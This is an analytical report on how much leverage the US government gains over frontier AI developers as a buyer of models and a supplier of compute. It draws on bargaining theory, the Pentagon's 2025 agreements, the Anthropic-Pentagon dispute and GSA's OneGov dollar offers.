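# Government as buyer of AI and as supplier of computing power: which gives more leverage over AI developers

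## What gives a government leverage over an AI developer?

A government can influence an AI company without passing a law, by attaching conditions when it buys the company's products or supplies the computing power the company needs. How much influence either method gives depends mostly on what each side would do if the deal fell through, a question economists studied long before there was an AI industry.

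The companies at issue are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train some of the most capable AI models in existence. They sell access to general-purpose models that write text and code and can carry out tasks with software tools. *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War), describes two common forms of sale. A client's engineers may use a subscription to Claude, Anthropic's model, to write, test and fix code. Or the client may build Claude into its own product through an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. Some of these clients sell the resulting product to the government, so an agency can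 use a developer's model without signing an agreement with the developer.

AI developers need compute, meaning chips and machine time, both to train models and to run them for customers. Before it has anything to sell, a developer runs large numbers of specialized chips, often for weeks or months, to adjust the model until it performs well. Every customer request then takes more chip time. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to unaudited company figures reported by The Indian Express in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It has to book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use.

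As a buyer, a government pays to use a finished model. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. As a supplier, a government provides public compute, which is computing power that it owns or pays for and allocates to others, for making or running models. Either way, the developer gets something it wants, and the government can ask for something besides money in return, such as a security standard, an early look at a new model, or a say in what the model will refuse to do.

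### How costly a condition can be

Leverage is the cost a government can get a developer to accept as a condition before the developer prefers to walk away. To put a number on it, let V be what the deal is worth to the developer before any condition, counting revenue and whatever else it hopes to gain. Let A be the worth of the developer's outside option, meaning what it gets if no deal is made, for instance by selling the same chip time to another customer. And let S be what the developer would lose elsewhere in its business if the government punished a refusal. A developer that accepts a condition of cost c ends up with V − c. A developer that refuses ends up with A − S. So it accepts only if

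c ≤ (V − A) + S

Suppose, as an invented example, that a contract is worth $30 million to a developer, and that the staff and chips it would tie up could earn $25 million elsewhere. If the government would do nothing worse than take its business away, S is 0, and the developer will accept a condition that costs it at most $5 million. The contract's value alone is therefore a poor measure of the government's leverage. If a refusal would also cost the developer $200 million in sales to other customers, the limit rises to $205 million. Even if the contract were worth only $26 million, the limit would then be $201 million.

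A developer will give less weight to a punishment it doubts will happen. If it sees a one in ten chance that the government carries out the threat and the courts let it stand, the 200 counts as 20 and the limit falls to 25.

The same arithmetic works for subsidized compute. In another invented example, a developer expects a training run to be worth 150. Private cloud companies would charge 100 for the chip time, and the government offers it for 60. The developer would clear 90 (V) on the public machine and 50 (A) on a private one, so it will accept a condition that costs it up to 40, the size of the subsidy. If the run were worth 1,000, the limit would still be 40, because the developer could buy the chip time at the market price.

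That changes if the developer can't buy elsewhere, either because nobody has chips to sell or because it doesn't have the 100. A is then 0 and the limit is 90. A public machine can therefore give a government considerable leverage over a start-up or a university laboratory, but not much over a frontier developer. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on terms that run into 2029. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same prospectus, the blogger thezvi puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion. Such a company can get computing power elsewhere, at least before a training run begins. Once it is halfway through a run on a public machine, moving takes time and engineering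 work, so its alternatives are worse than when it signed.

### Why a big budget is not enough

A government's size as a customer may not be enough to give it leverage over an AI developer. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), the Pentagon is the US government's biggest technology buyer, and its requirements for contractors can become de facto rules well beyond military systems. But May and Lee (2022), in *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels*, a background note for the competition committee of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, distinguish monopsony power from bargaining power. In its pure form, monopsony power belongs to a single buyer facing many small sellers, which can push the price down by buying less. The buyer lacks this power if the sellers can sell elsewhere, or if they earn only the minimum that keeps them in business and so have nothing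 to lose. Bargaining power arises when there are few buyers and few sellers, and the buyer then only has to threaten to buy less.

When one government deals with a handful of frontier developers, its leverage depends on bargaining power, which, on May and Lee's account, depends chiefly on the seller's alternatives. A buyer is weak against a seller with many other customers, but stronger if switching to those customers is costly or risky for the seller, or if they would replace only part of the lost sales.

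May and Lee add that sellers whose costs stay the same however much they sell are especially exposed, because a lost sale saves them nothing. Whether this describes an AI developer depends on how busy its chips are. It has already paid for training by the time it sells anything, and it has committed itself to much of its computing capacity years in advance. If some of that capacity is idle, losing a government contract costs the developer nearly all of the contract's revenue. If other customers are waiting for chip time, the developer sells them the government's share and loses little. A government's leverage as a buyer therefore falls as private demand for AI rises, and its purchasing officers don't control that demand.

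### The government's own alternative

A buyer's leverage also depends on its alternatives, which are sometimes poor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is worth 60 to a ministry, that a condition the ministry wants would add 10, and that the best rival model would be worth only 20 after the cost of rebuilding the ministry's systems around it. If the developer refuses the condition, the ministry must choose between 60 and 20, and it will stay. A developer that knows these numbers can ignore the ministry's threat to leave.

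Having other sellers gives a government less leverage over an AI developer if switching to them takes months. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", according to an Anthropic executive's account that the US District Court treated as unrebutted. But *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

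### Where under the limit a deal settles

The formula gives a ceiling, and a government may get much less. The standard starting point on this is Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, which was meant to cover one seller facing one buyer, trade between states, and wage talks between an employer and a union. Nash assumed two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and he set the outcome without cooperation at zero for both. He required that no other available deal be better for both sides, that removing options the bargainers would not have chosen change nothing, and that the two sides gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. Only the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains meets all three conditions. If the bargainers can settle up in money, each makes the same profit.

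In the earlier example, the contract is worth 30 to the developer and its alternative is worth 25. Say the contract is worth 10 to the government and a rival's model would be worth 9. The developer gains 5 from the deal and the government gains 1. Nash's solution splits the total of 6 equally, so the developer gives up 2 and each side ends with 3. This assumes that a condition is worth as much to the government as the developer loses by accepting it, which is often false. The government could have asked for anything up to 5, but it gets less than half of that because it gains so little from the deal itself.

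In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call it naive to use outside options this way, as the point from which the gains are counted. Their analysis of how people would actually bargain predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would really take it, and in their experiment this prediction did well against the conventional one. On that view an outside option works as a floor. Equally patient bargainers would split the contract's joint value of 40 evenly, but the developer can get 25 elsewhere, so it gets 25 and the condition costs it the full 5. The government's outside option of 9 has no effect, since the government gets more than that in any case. The gap between 2 and 5 is a fair measure of how much the choice of theory matters here, and it is a reason to treat the formula as a limit rather than a forecast.

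Nash's simple case also leaves out punishment. It assumes that neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent, which amounts to setting S at 0. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to situations in which threats play a role, and a government bargaining with a company is one of these.

### Buying, excluding and making law

An ordinary customer can only pressure an AI developer by taking its money elsewhere, but a government has other roles besides buyer. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes the US government as "simultaneously the largest buyer, the rule writer, and the gatekeeper to federal business." Public argument tends to blur these roles.

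If a government declines to buy, the developer loses only V − A. Such a decision is rarely controversial. In the Anthropic case, the US District Court noted that everyone, including the company, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look for another seller.

Excluding a developer means stopping others from buying from it, and it is the main source of a large S. When the Pentagon moved against Anthropic in February 2026, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any commercial business with the company. The court explained that under such a ban, a firm that used Claude to run its customer-service chatbot could not be a defense contractor. The harm depends on how many of the developer's private customers also want government work, not on the size of the developer's own government contracts. It also depends on whether the ban survives in court, and a preliminary injunction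 blocked this one within a month.

Laws apply even to developers that want nothing from the government. Tillipman points out that a contract binds only the parties who signed it. A developer can also turn down public compute, but it cannot refuse to follow a statute and carry on as before unless it leaves the country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a law under which only frontier developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems. This proposal also relies on compute, since the rules would apply to training runs that use more than a certain amount of it, but the state would not have to own any chips.

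Purchase terms can nonetheless have some of the effects of a law. Tillipman's example is Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. It placed no duty on the commercial market, but sellers found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, and other large buyers began asking for the same paperwork. A condition in an AI contract could spread the same way if a separate government version of the model were expensive to maintain. Otherwise, the condition would apply only to the government's version.

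### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a deal as a single event, but governments and their suppliers deal with each other repeatedly. A developer that gives way once may expect the next demand sooner, so it has more to lose than the first concession alone. A government that punishes one developer also warns the others. Tillipman observes that federal contractors rarely walk away from the government and instead fight over the terms by lobbying, commenting and suing. But May and Lee warn that buyers who behave unpredictably, for instance by demanding discounts after the fact, leave suppliers less able and less willing to invest.

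A government deal's effects on a developer's reputation and staff are harder to estimate. In late February 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, and within days it announced amendments, including new language against domestic surveillance. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash: hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott had helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. OpenAI had evidently underestimated the harm the original terms would do it, part of which came from people outside the negotiations.

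All of this can go into c, the cost of the condition, and so can a founder's conviction that some uses of a model are wrong at any price. But if c can include anything, the formula can explain any outcome after the fact, because any refusal can be put down to c being too high. The formula is more useful where outsiders can check its terms: the share of a developer's revenue that comes from the government, the private price of the chip time on offer, and the amount of other business that a ban would affect.

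## How much is government business worth to a frontier developer?

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that let it spend up to $200 million with each company, but it committed just under $2 million to each at signing. These agreements are a good test of how much a frontier developer stands to lose as a government supplier, because the Pentagon published the terms and revenue figures exist for OpenAI and Anthropic.

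### What the Pentagon bought

OpenAI signed first, on 16 June 2025, with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon unit responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. On 14 July the CDAO announced awards to the other three with the same ceiling, which brought the combined ceiling to $800 million.

All four are fixed-amount "other transaction" agreements for prototypes. These are exempt from most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts, so the Pentagon can deal quickly with companies that don't usually work for it. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often award a production contract without a new competition, and that contract may matter more to the companies than the prototype agreement. Sources differ on how long the agreements last. In its notices, the Pentagon expected all four projects to finish by July 2026, but Anthropic announced a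 two-year agreement, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, gives an end date of July 2027 for it.

CDAO (2025) said in its July announcement that the companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic system takes steps on its own instead of only producing text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gave the example of software that books a vacation as well as suggesting an itinerary, and noted that CDAO did not specify the mission areas.

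The companies were a little more specific. OpenAI described a pilot program that would look at how service members and their families get health care, the Pentagon's data on its programs and purchases, and cyber defense. It said every use had to follow its usage policies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reported that Google would provide its own AI chips for training models, software agents, and access to its data centers in the continental United States. So in Google's case, the developer was supplying computing power to the government.

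### What the Pentagon committed

When OpenAI's award was announced, Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted its one-year schedule with other big Pentagon technology contracts, whose huge advertised totals are spread over several years, in some cases a decade. But HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that by 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised its commitment from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999.

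The database also lists $1,999,998 for each of the other three. Google's entry is HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*. The remaining entry, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, is for AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company that must be xAI's contracting entity, since its agreement has the same terms as Anthropic's and the next number in sequence. These three entries date from August 2025 and would not include anything the Pentagon added later. On the figures available, the Pentagon had committed just under $8 million of the $800 million, or 1%.

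The database lists obligations, meaning money the government has legally bound itself to pay, so its figures are an upper limit on what each developer had received under the agreement by that date. OpenAI also got other defense work. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists a one-year agreement from October 2025 in which US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to the company for "AI platform training". That is nearly twice what CDAO had committed to it under an agreement whose ceiling was 57 times as high.

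A developer deciding whether to refuse a condition would count the other $198 million only to the extent that it expected the Pentagon to spend it. If it saw a one in four chance of getting the full amount and otherwise expected nothing more, the agreement would be worth $51.5 million in expected revenue, and less in profit because of the cost of running the models. But the uncommitted money also gives the Pentagon leverage, because it can withhold the money without breaking a contract. A developer that has already received most of a contract's value has less reason to be accommodating than one still hoping for it.

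### The share of revenue

Spread evenly over two years, the full $200 million comes to $100 million a year. OpenAI reported a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $10 billion in June 2025, the month it signed, so the ceiling was worth 1% of its revenue a year. Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälyfirma Anthropic on ällistyttävässä kasvuvauhdissa* (2025), an article on a Finnish investment site, cites a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the business put Anthropic's run rate at about $3 billion at the end of May 2025. On that figure, the ceiling was worth 3.3% a year.

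By late 2026 both shares of revenue had fallen sharply. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the three months to the end of September, according to its amended stock-market filing as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Four quarters at that level would total $67.8 billion. OpenAI's latest annualized revenue figure is about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

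| Developer and date | Annualized revenue | Basis | Full ceiling ($100 million a year) | Money committed ($1 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | Company figure | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $50 billion | Press report | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $3 billion | Unnamed sources | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $67.8 billion | Company filing | 0.15% | 0.0015% |

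Google and xAI are missing from the table because both belong to larger groups, whose total revenue would reveal little about their AI sales.

These figures vary in quality, and a higher one for OpenAI was also reported. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. EconoTimes reports that it stayed flat at about $50 billion over the following two months, which would mean it was also about $50 billion in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites another unnamed person for revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. A company growing that fast could end a $10 billion quarter at a rate of $50 billion a year, but $70 billion is hard to reconcile with that quarter unless sales jumped in September or the sources were counting something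 else. If the higher figure were right, the ceiling would be 0.14% of OpenAI's revenue instead of 0.2%.

Other methods of calculation change the result more. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million within a year, as its own notices implied, every share would double, and Anthropic's at signing would reach 6.7%, the highest the figures allow. Using actual 2025 revenue gives something in between. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's at $13.07 billion, based on a leaked audited statement that the Financial Times verified. A ceiling of $100 million a year would be 2.2% of Anthropic's revenue and 0.8% of OpenAI's.

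The Straits Times also warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The effect on these shares is small, at least for Anthropic. It paid cloud companies about $351 million in 2025 to distribute its models, and it counts such fees as an expense rather than subtracting them from revenue. Subtracting them would cut its 2025 revenue by about 8%.

The Pentagon's ceiling stayed at $200 million while Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about 23-fold in sixteen months, so this shrinkage came entirely from Anthropic's growth. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, the company took in $2 million roughly every 16 minutes and the whole $200 million in a little over a day.

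Anthropic's other customers give a fairer sense of scale. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 of them had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months, and around 250 had brought in at least $10 million. If the Pentagon spent $2 million over two years, it would only just reach the $1 million annual threshold. If it spent the full ceiling, it would reach ten times the $10 million threshold. Anthropic would certainly fight to keep a customer that large, but it would still have around 250 others bringing in at least $10 million each.

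Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that its contracts with government agencies together bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters report in Mint, *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that figure is for 2025, they brought in less than $46 million that year.

### What developers get besides money

If government work offered only revenue on this scale, a developer could turn down almost any burdensome condition. Developers behave as if they expect more. OpenAI and xAI both used their 2025 awards to launch business units for government customers. In September 2026 OpenAI waived its license fee and half its usage charges for governments (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). A company that gives up revenue to win a customer expects a return later or in some other form.

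Government business may make a developer more credible to other customers, since a bank or hospital might reasonably think that a model good enough for the Pentagon is secure enough for its own records. The nearest thing to a test of this came when Anthropic lost official approval. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models.

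Private customers did not follow the Pentagon in leaving Anthropic. The company's revenue rose about 145% in the second quarter of 2026, when the dispute was public and the Pentagon was leaving, from about $4.7 billion to $11.56 billion. The first-quarter figure is the nine-month total of $33.24 billion minus the two later quarters. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but the Straits Times links the shift in momentum to OpenAI's new models and aggressive price cuts rather than to the dispute.

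This evidence comes from one company in one unusual year. The early injunction left cautious customers with less to fear than the Pentagon's announcement suggested, and some people came to Claude because the company had refused. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the dispute. Still, the episode makes it hard to believe that a large part of Anthropic's commercial demand depended on the Pentagon's endorsement.

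Sales through defense contractors are probably worth more than the direct contracts. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a reposted New York Times article, explains that the Pentagon came to use Anthropic's models so widely because the company had agreed to integrate them with the software of Palantir, a data-analytics company already approved for classified work. CDAO's announcement also listed several platforms through which military staff could already reach commercial models, including an Army workspace powered by the firm Ask Sage and the Maven Smart System. In those cases the contractor or platform operator may be the one paying the developer. The "less than 1%" in Anthropic's prospectus covers contracts with government agencies and, on a plain reading, excludes such sales. It therefore understates the government's share, by an amount nobody outside the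 company can calculate.

The cloud companies matter still more. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, about $2.16 billion, by offering Claude on their own platforms and collecting payment. That is more than twenty times what Anthropic could have earned from the Pentagon in a year at the full ceiling. Google also holds one of the four Pentagon agreements, so Hegseth's ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from a company that supplies it with chips, sells Claude and is one of its main investors. In the formula, S could be many times V, before any discount for the chance that the courts would step in.

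Access to officials is harder to value, and it seems to depend less on contracts than people usually assume. In June 2026, four months after the president's order, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut them off for all customers to comply. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case, and the department later lifted the restrictions. In late September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dinner with President Trump. A company with almost no federal revenue and a public quarrel with the Pentagon could still get officials to listen, presumably because its models had become too important to ignore.

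Being heard by officials does not guarantee influence over policy. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Trump has largely rejected the calls for more regulation that followed. The lifting of the export restrictions does not prove that Anthropic's arguments worked. Unlike a dinner, a defense contract brings regular contact with the officers who write requirements, and CDAO described the awards as a way for the companies to understand national security needs better. But there is little evidence that contractors got better policy as a result. All four developers received awards with the same ceiling in July 2025, and seven months later one of them was facing a ban.

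### Losing the contract and losing favor

Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence of what the company fears. Reuters compared it with that of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which told investors that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business and that it could lose existing and future work if they worsened. SpaceX is therefore exposed through its sales to the government. Anthropic warned investors more broadly that the government's view of the company could affect its commercial customers, partners and employees, and that measures like those of February and June could seriously harm its reputation whatever the final outcome.

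Such warnings deserve some caution. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out, and saying that something "could" happen does not quantify the risk. Still, Anthropic earns less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, and it would have little reason to dwell on official attitudes if those contracts were all it could lose.

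Anthropic went public in November 2026 and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale, roughly 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Amodei said that day that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The money makes that promise credible when the only threat is a canceled contract, but much less so against an export restriction or a ban on contractors, which can stop the company from selling at all.

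### What federal spending would have to be

Headline totals for federal AI spending are a poor guide to the government's leverage over developers, because they tend to mix purchases of models with research grants, autonomous weapons and contractors' labor. Leverage depends on how much reaches the developers themselves. To account for a tenth of the revenue of both OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would have to spend about $5 billion a year with OpenAI and $6.8 billion with Anthropic, on the latest figures. Together, that is nearly sixty times what the two 2025 agreements would bring in each year at their full ceilings.

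The Pentagon could afford to spend $11.8 billion, which would be a little over 1% of an annual budget that Breaking Defense put at roughly a trillion dollars. The four 2025 agreements, at full value, come to less than 0.05% of that budget a year. The government's share is therefore small more because it has chosen to buy little than because it could not afford more.

This target would have risen before the government could spend money requested to meet it. The president normally sends Congress a budget request months before the fiscal year begins, agencies then need more time to sign contracts, and in the sixteen months after May 2025 Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than any budget could. In late 2026, however, the target looked easier to reach. OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown for two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections. Anthropic's growth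 had slowed, and the company had returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

Anthropic had also signed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing, equal to around 13 years of revenue at its latest rate. If private demand falls short of what Anthropic assumed in making those commitments, the company would find it much harder to refuse a government offering a few billion dollars a year for the idle chips.

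## Who gained from selling AI to federal agencies for a dollar?

While the Pentagon was offering developers up to $200 million each, civilian agencies were paying some of the same companies a dollar or less. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for the rest of the US government, arranged these sales through OneGov, a program it began in April 2025 to negotiate software prices for all agencies as a single customer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's near-free offers ended in autumn 2026, so we can compare what each side gave up with what it got.

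### The dollar offers

On 6 August 2025 GSA announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1. OpenAI added training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Agencies had previously paid $191 per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

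Anthropic followed on 12 August, offering Claude for $1 to the executive, legislative and judicial branches. The original price was per agency. GSA's 2025 announcement offered "Access for $1 Per Agency", and *OneGov Initiative*, the order page of Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the sales, described the offer as "Priced per organization". These are the closest public evidence of what GSA agreed. GSA's ordering portal, *OneGov IT*, later listed Claude at "$1 per User", as did press reports, so the unit may have changed in the last months. Either way, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid at most $1,000.

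GSA had advertised access to Anthropic's "frontier models" for a dollar, but Carahsoft sold only Haiku and Sonnet under the offer, leaving out the larger and more expensive Opus. That limited how much of Anthropic's chip time the offer could use.

On 21 August, Google announced a price of $0.47 per agency for its Gemini models. xAI then offered Grok for $0.42, and Perplexity, a search company whose product uses several developers' models, charged $0.25.

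Some contracting specialists objected. Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* describes their complaints. One was that commercial AI services typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, so agencies could not easily show that a price of $1 was reasonable, as the rules require. Critics also warned that a very low first-year price, with no clear price for later years, could reduce competition when the offers ended.

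### What replaced them

Six weeks before the three largest offers were due to end, agencies did not know what they would pay next. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Carahsoft told Gemini customers they would have to renew at a per-user price and ChatGPT customers that their price would depend on how many users they had, but it gave no renewal terms for Claude. Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) reported that in September the Center for Procurement Advocacy, whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft, urged the administration to publish a list of expiry dates, expected price increases and participating agencies.

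OpenAI was the first company to settle on a new agreement with GSA, which took effect on 1 October 2026 and lasts 27 months. Agencies now pay for each token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, at half OpenAI's usual price. They have no minimum order or spending commitment. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that the company also waived a license fee of $15 per user per month. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms.

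Anthropic's offer was originally due to end on 10 August. The company extended it to the end of September, and then to the end of October (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). On 27 October, eight months after the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude, GSA and Anthropic announced a 40% discount on tokens, again with no minimum purchase, giving agencies four days' notice before the old offer lapsed.

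Google instead kept its nominal price. GSA moved the end date from 30 September to 15 November, and then to February 2027, according to GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November. (SI stands for super intelligence, the label US agencies have put on AI products since that autumn.)

| Company | Nominal price per agency | When the nominal price ends | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | Ended 30 September 2026 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
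| Anthropic | $1 (later listed as per user) | Ended 31 October 2026 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | February 2027 | None listed |
| xAI | $0.42 | March 2027 | None listed |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | March 2027 | None listed |

OpenAI's new terms give agencies a percentage discount, so agencies would pay more if OpenAI raised its list prices, unless the agreement also caps prices. GSA called the terms "stable, discounted pricing" but announced no cap.

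### GSA's savings figures

In April 2026, GSA claimed that OneGov had saved the government $1.1 billion in its first year. By September the figure was $1.68 billion, about $1.4 billion of it from AI agreements. By late October, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the figure had passed $1.8 billion, with about $1.6 billion from AI.

These figures measure discounts, so they depend on the price GSA assumes agencies would otherwise have paid. A GSA spokesperson explained in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026) that the agency subtracts the price paid from the commercial list price and multiplies the difference by the quantity bought. Where GSA has no sales data, it adds savings reported by the sellers, who have an incentive to report large ones.

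A rough calculation suggests that the claimed $1.4 billion saving depends heavily on this assumption. GSA said in September that its AI agreements had expanded access for about 3.5 million federal employees. The saving comes to $400 for each of them, near the top of the $240 to $420 a year that commercial services typically charge per user. Agencies could already get ChatGPT for $191, and one subscription per employee at that price would have cost about $670 million, less than half the claimed saving. Some employees have access to more than one product, which would explain part of the gap.

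Few agencies would have bought a subscription for every employee at either price. If they would otherwise have paid $191 each for one employee in five, a hypothetical proportion, the savings would be about $134 million. The other employees got a useful tool for almost nothing, but GSA saved taxpayers no money on them, because agencies would not have bought those subscriptions.

Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said some agencies had used OneGov prices to negotiate their own contracts elsewhere (*OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*, Washington Technology, 2026). GSA may not have counted the money they saved this way.

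### What the developers paid and what they may get back

The offers cost the developers little compared with their other sales. OpenAI said that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT through its existing agreements. A million subscriptions at $191 a year would have earned it $191 million annually, or 0.4% of its annualized revenue in late 2026. Most of those subscriptions would never have been sold at that price, so OpenAI's cost was mainly chip time, which depends on how much people used the product.

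*GSA's OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (Washington Technology, 2025) compares the offers to the loss leaders that suppliers used to sell the columnist's family restaurant, pricing one item below cost in the hope of selling others at a profit. Anthropic's own forecast gives some idea of what it might earn. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the company's new discounts would save the government $1 billion. At 40% off, that means $2.5 billion of usage at list prices, for which governments would pay $1.5 billion, or about $670 million a year over the 27 months to January 2029.

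The seller forecasts sales of $670 million a year, at least 14 times what Anthropic appears to have earned from government contracts in 2025. The seller has not published its method, and the forecast includes state and local governments. Even $670 million would be only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, too little to give agencies much leverage.

### One agency's bill

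Under token pricing, an agency's costs depend on how its staff use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 1,000 employees using ChatGPT and that the list price averages $5 per million tokens across input and output. 900 employees use it for drafting and questions, at half a million tokens a month each. The other 100 use it for coding or long automated tasks, at 20 million tokens a month each.

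Together they use 2.45 billion tokens a month, or 29.4 billion a year, which would cost $147,000 at list price. With OpenAI's 50% discount, the agency pays $73,500. That is more than the $1 it paid a year earlier, but less than the $191,000 it would have paid at the subscription price before OneGov.

If the 100 heavy users triple their use and nobody else changes, the bill rises to $193,500, slightly more than the old subscriptions would have cost. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who warned that a few heavy users can run up most of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits for the same reason.

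Switching to a cheaper supplier would itself cost the agency money. If each employee lost two hours to learning a new product and rebuilding saved projects, at $50 an hour, the switch would cost $100,000, or about $44,000 a year over the 27 months of the agreement. A rival with an equally good model would have to undercut the $73,500 bill by 60% before the agency saved anything. Against the larger bill of $193,500, a 23% cut would be enough, unless the heavy users had also built software around ChatGPT that would be expensive to replace.

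The same $44,000 a year would weaken any threat by the agency to leave over something other than price, such as a stricter rule on its data. Before anyone there had used the product, the agency faced no such cost and could have chosen any of the five sellers.

### Does the dollar lock agencies in?

Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman warned in a March 2026 paper, quoted by FedScoop, that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She advised agencies to secure terms while the prices were still promotional. In her view, the deals may not tie agencies to one product technically, but an agency that leaves has to undo people's habits and months of work organized around the tool. She noted that federal purchasing rules already warn against sellers who enter below cost, because early discounts can weaken the buyer's position later.

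GSA says on its portal that OneGov does not create lock-in. Agencies choose among competing products, and they must still obtain quotes and follow the normal ordering rules. Under the new agreements they do not commit to any spending, so they can stop at any time. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, argues that the government loses leverage when agencies buy separately, since they get different terms and make duplicate purchases.

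So far the prices support GSA more than Tillipman. OpenAI and Anthropic ended their nominal prices, but both gave large discounts, and Google stayed at $0.47 while its rivals began charging for use. An agency that disliked its token bill could move some of the work to Gemini for almost nothing, at least until February. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had expected companies to base renewal prices on each agency's usage during the promotion, which could have let them charge the most dependent agencies the most. GSA prevented that by negotiating the same discounted terms for every agency.

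The Pentagon says it had moved most of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by June, which also suggests that organizations can leave a supplier when they have to. But it was acting on an order from the top, and an ordinary agency weighing a price increase has no such order.

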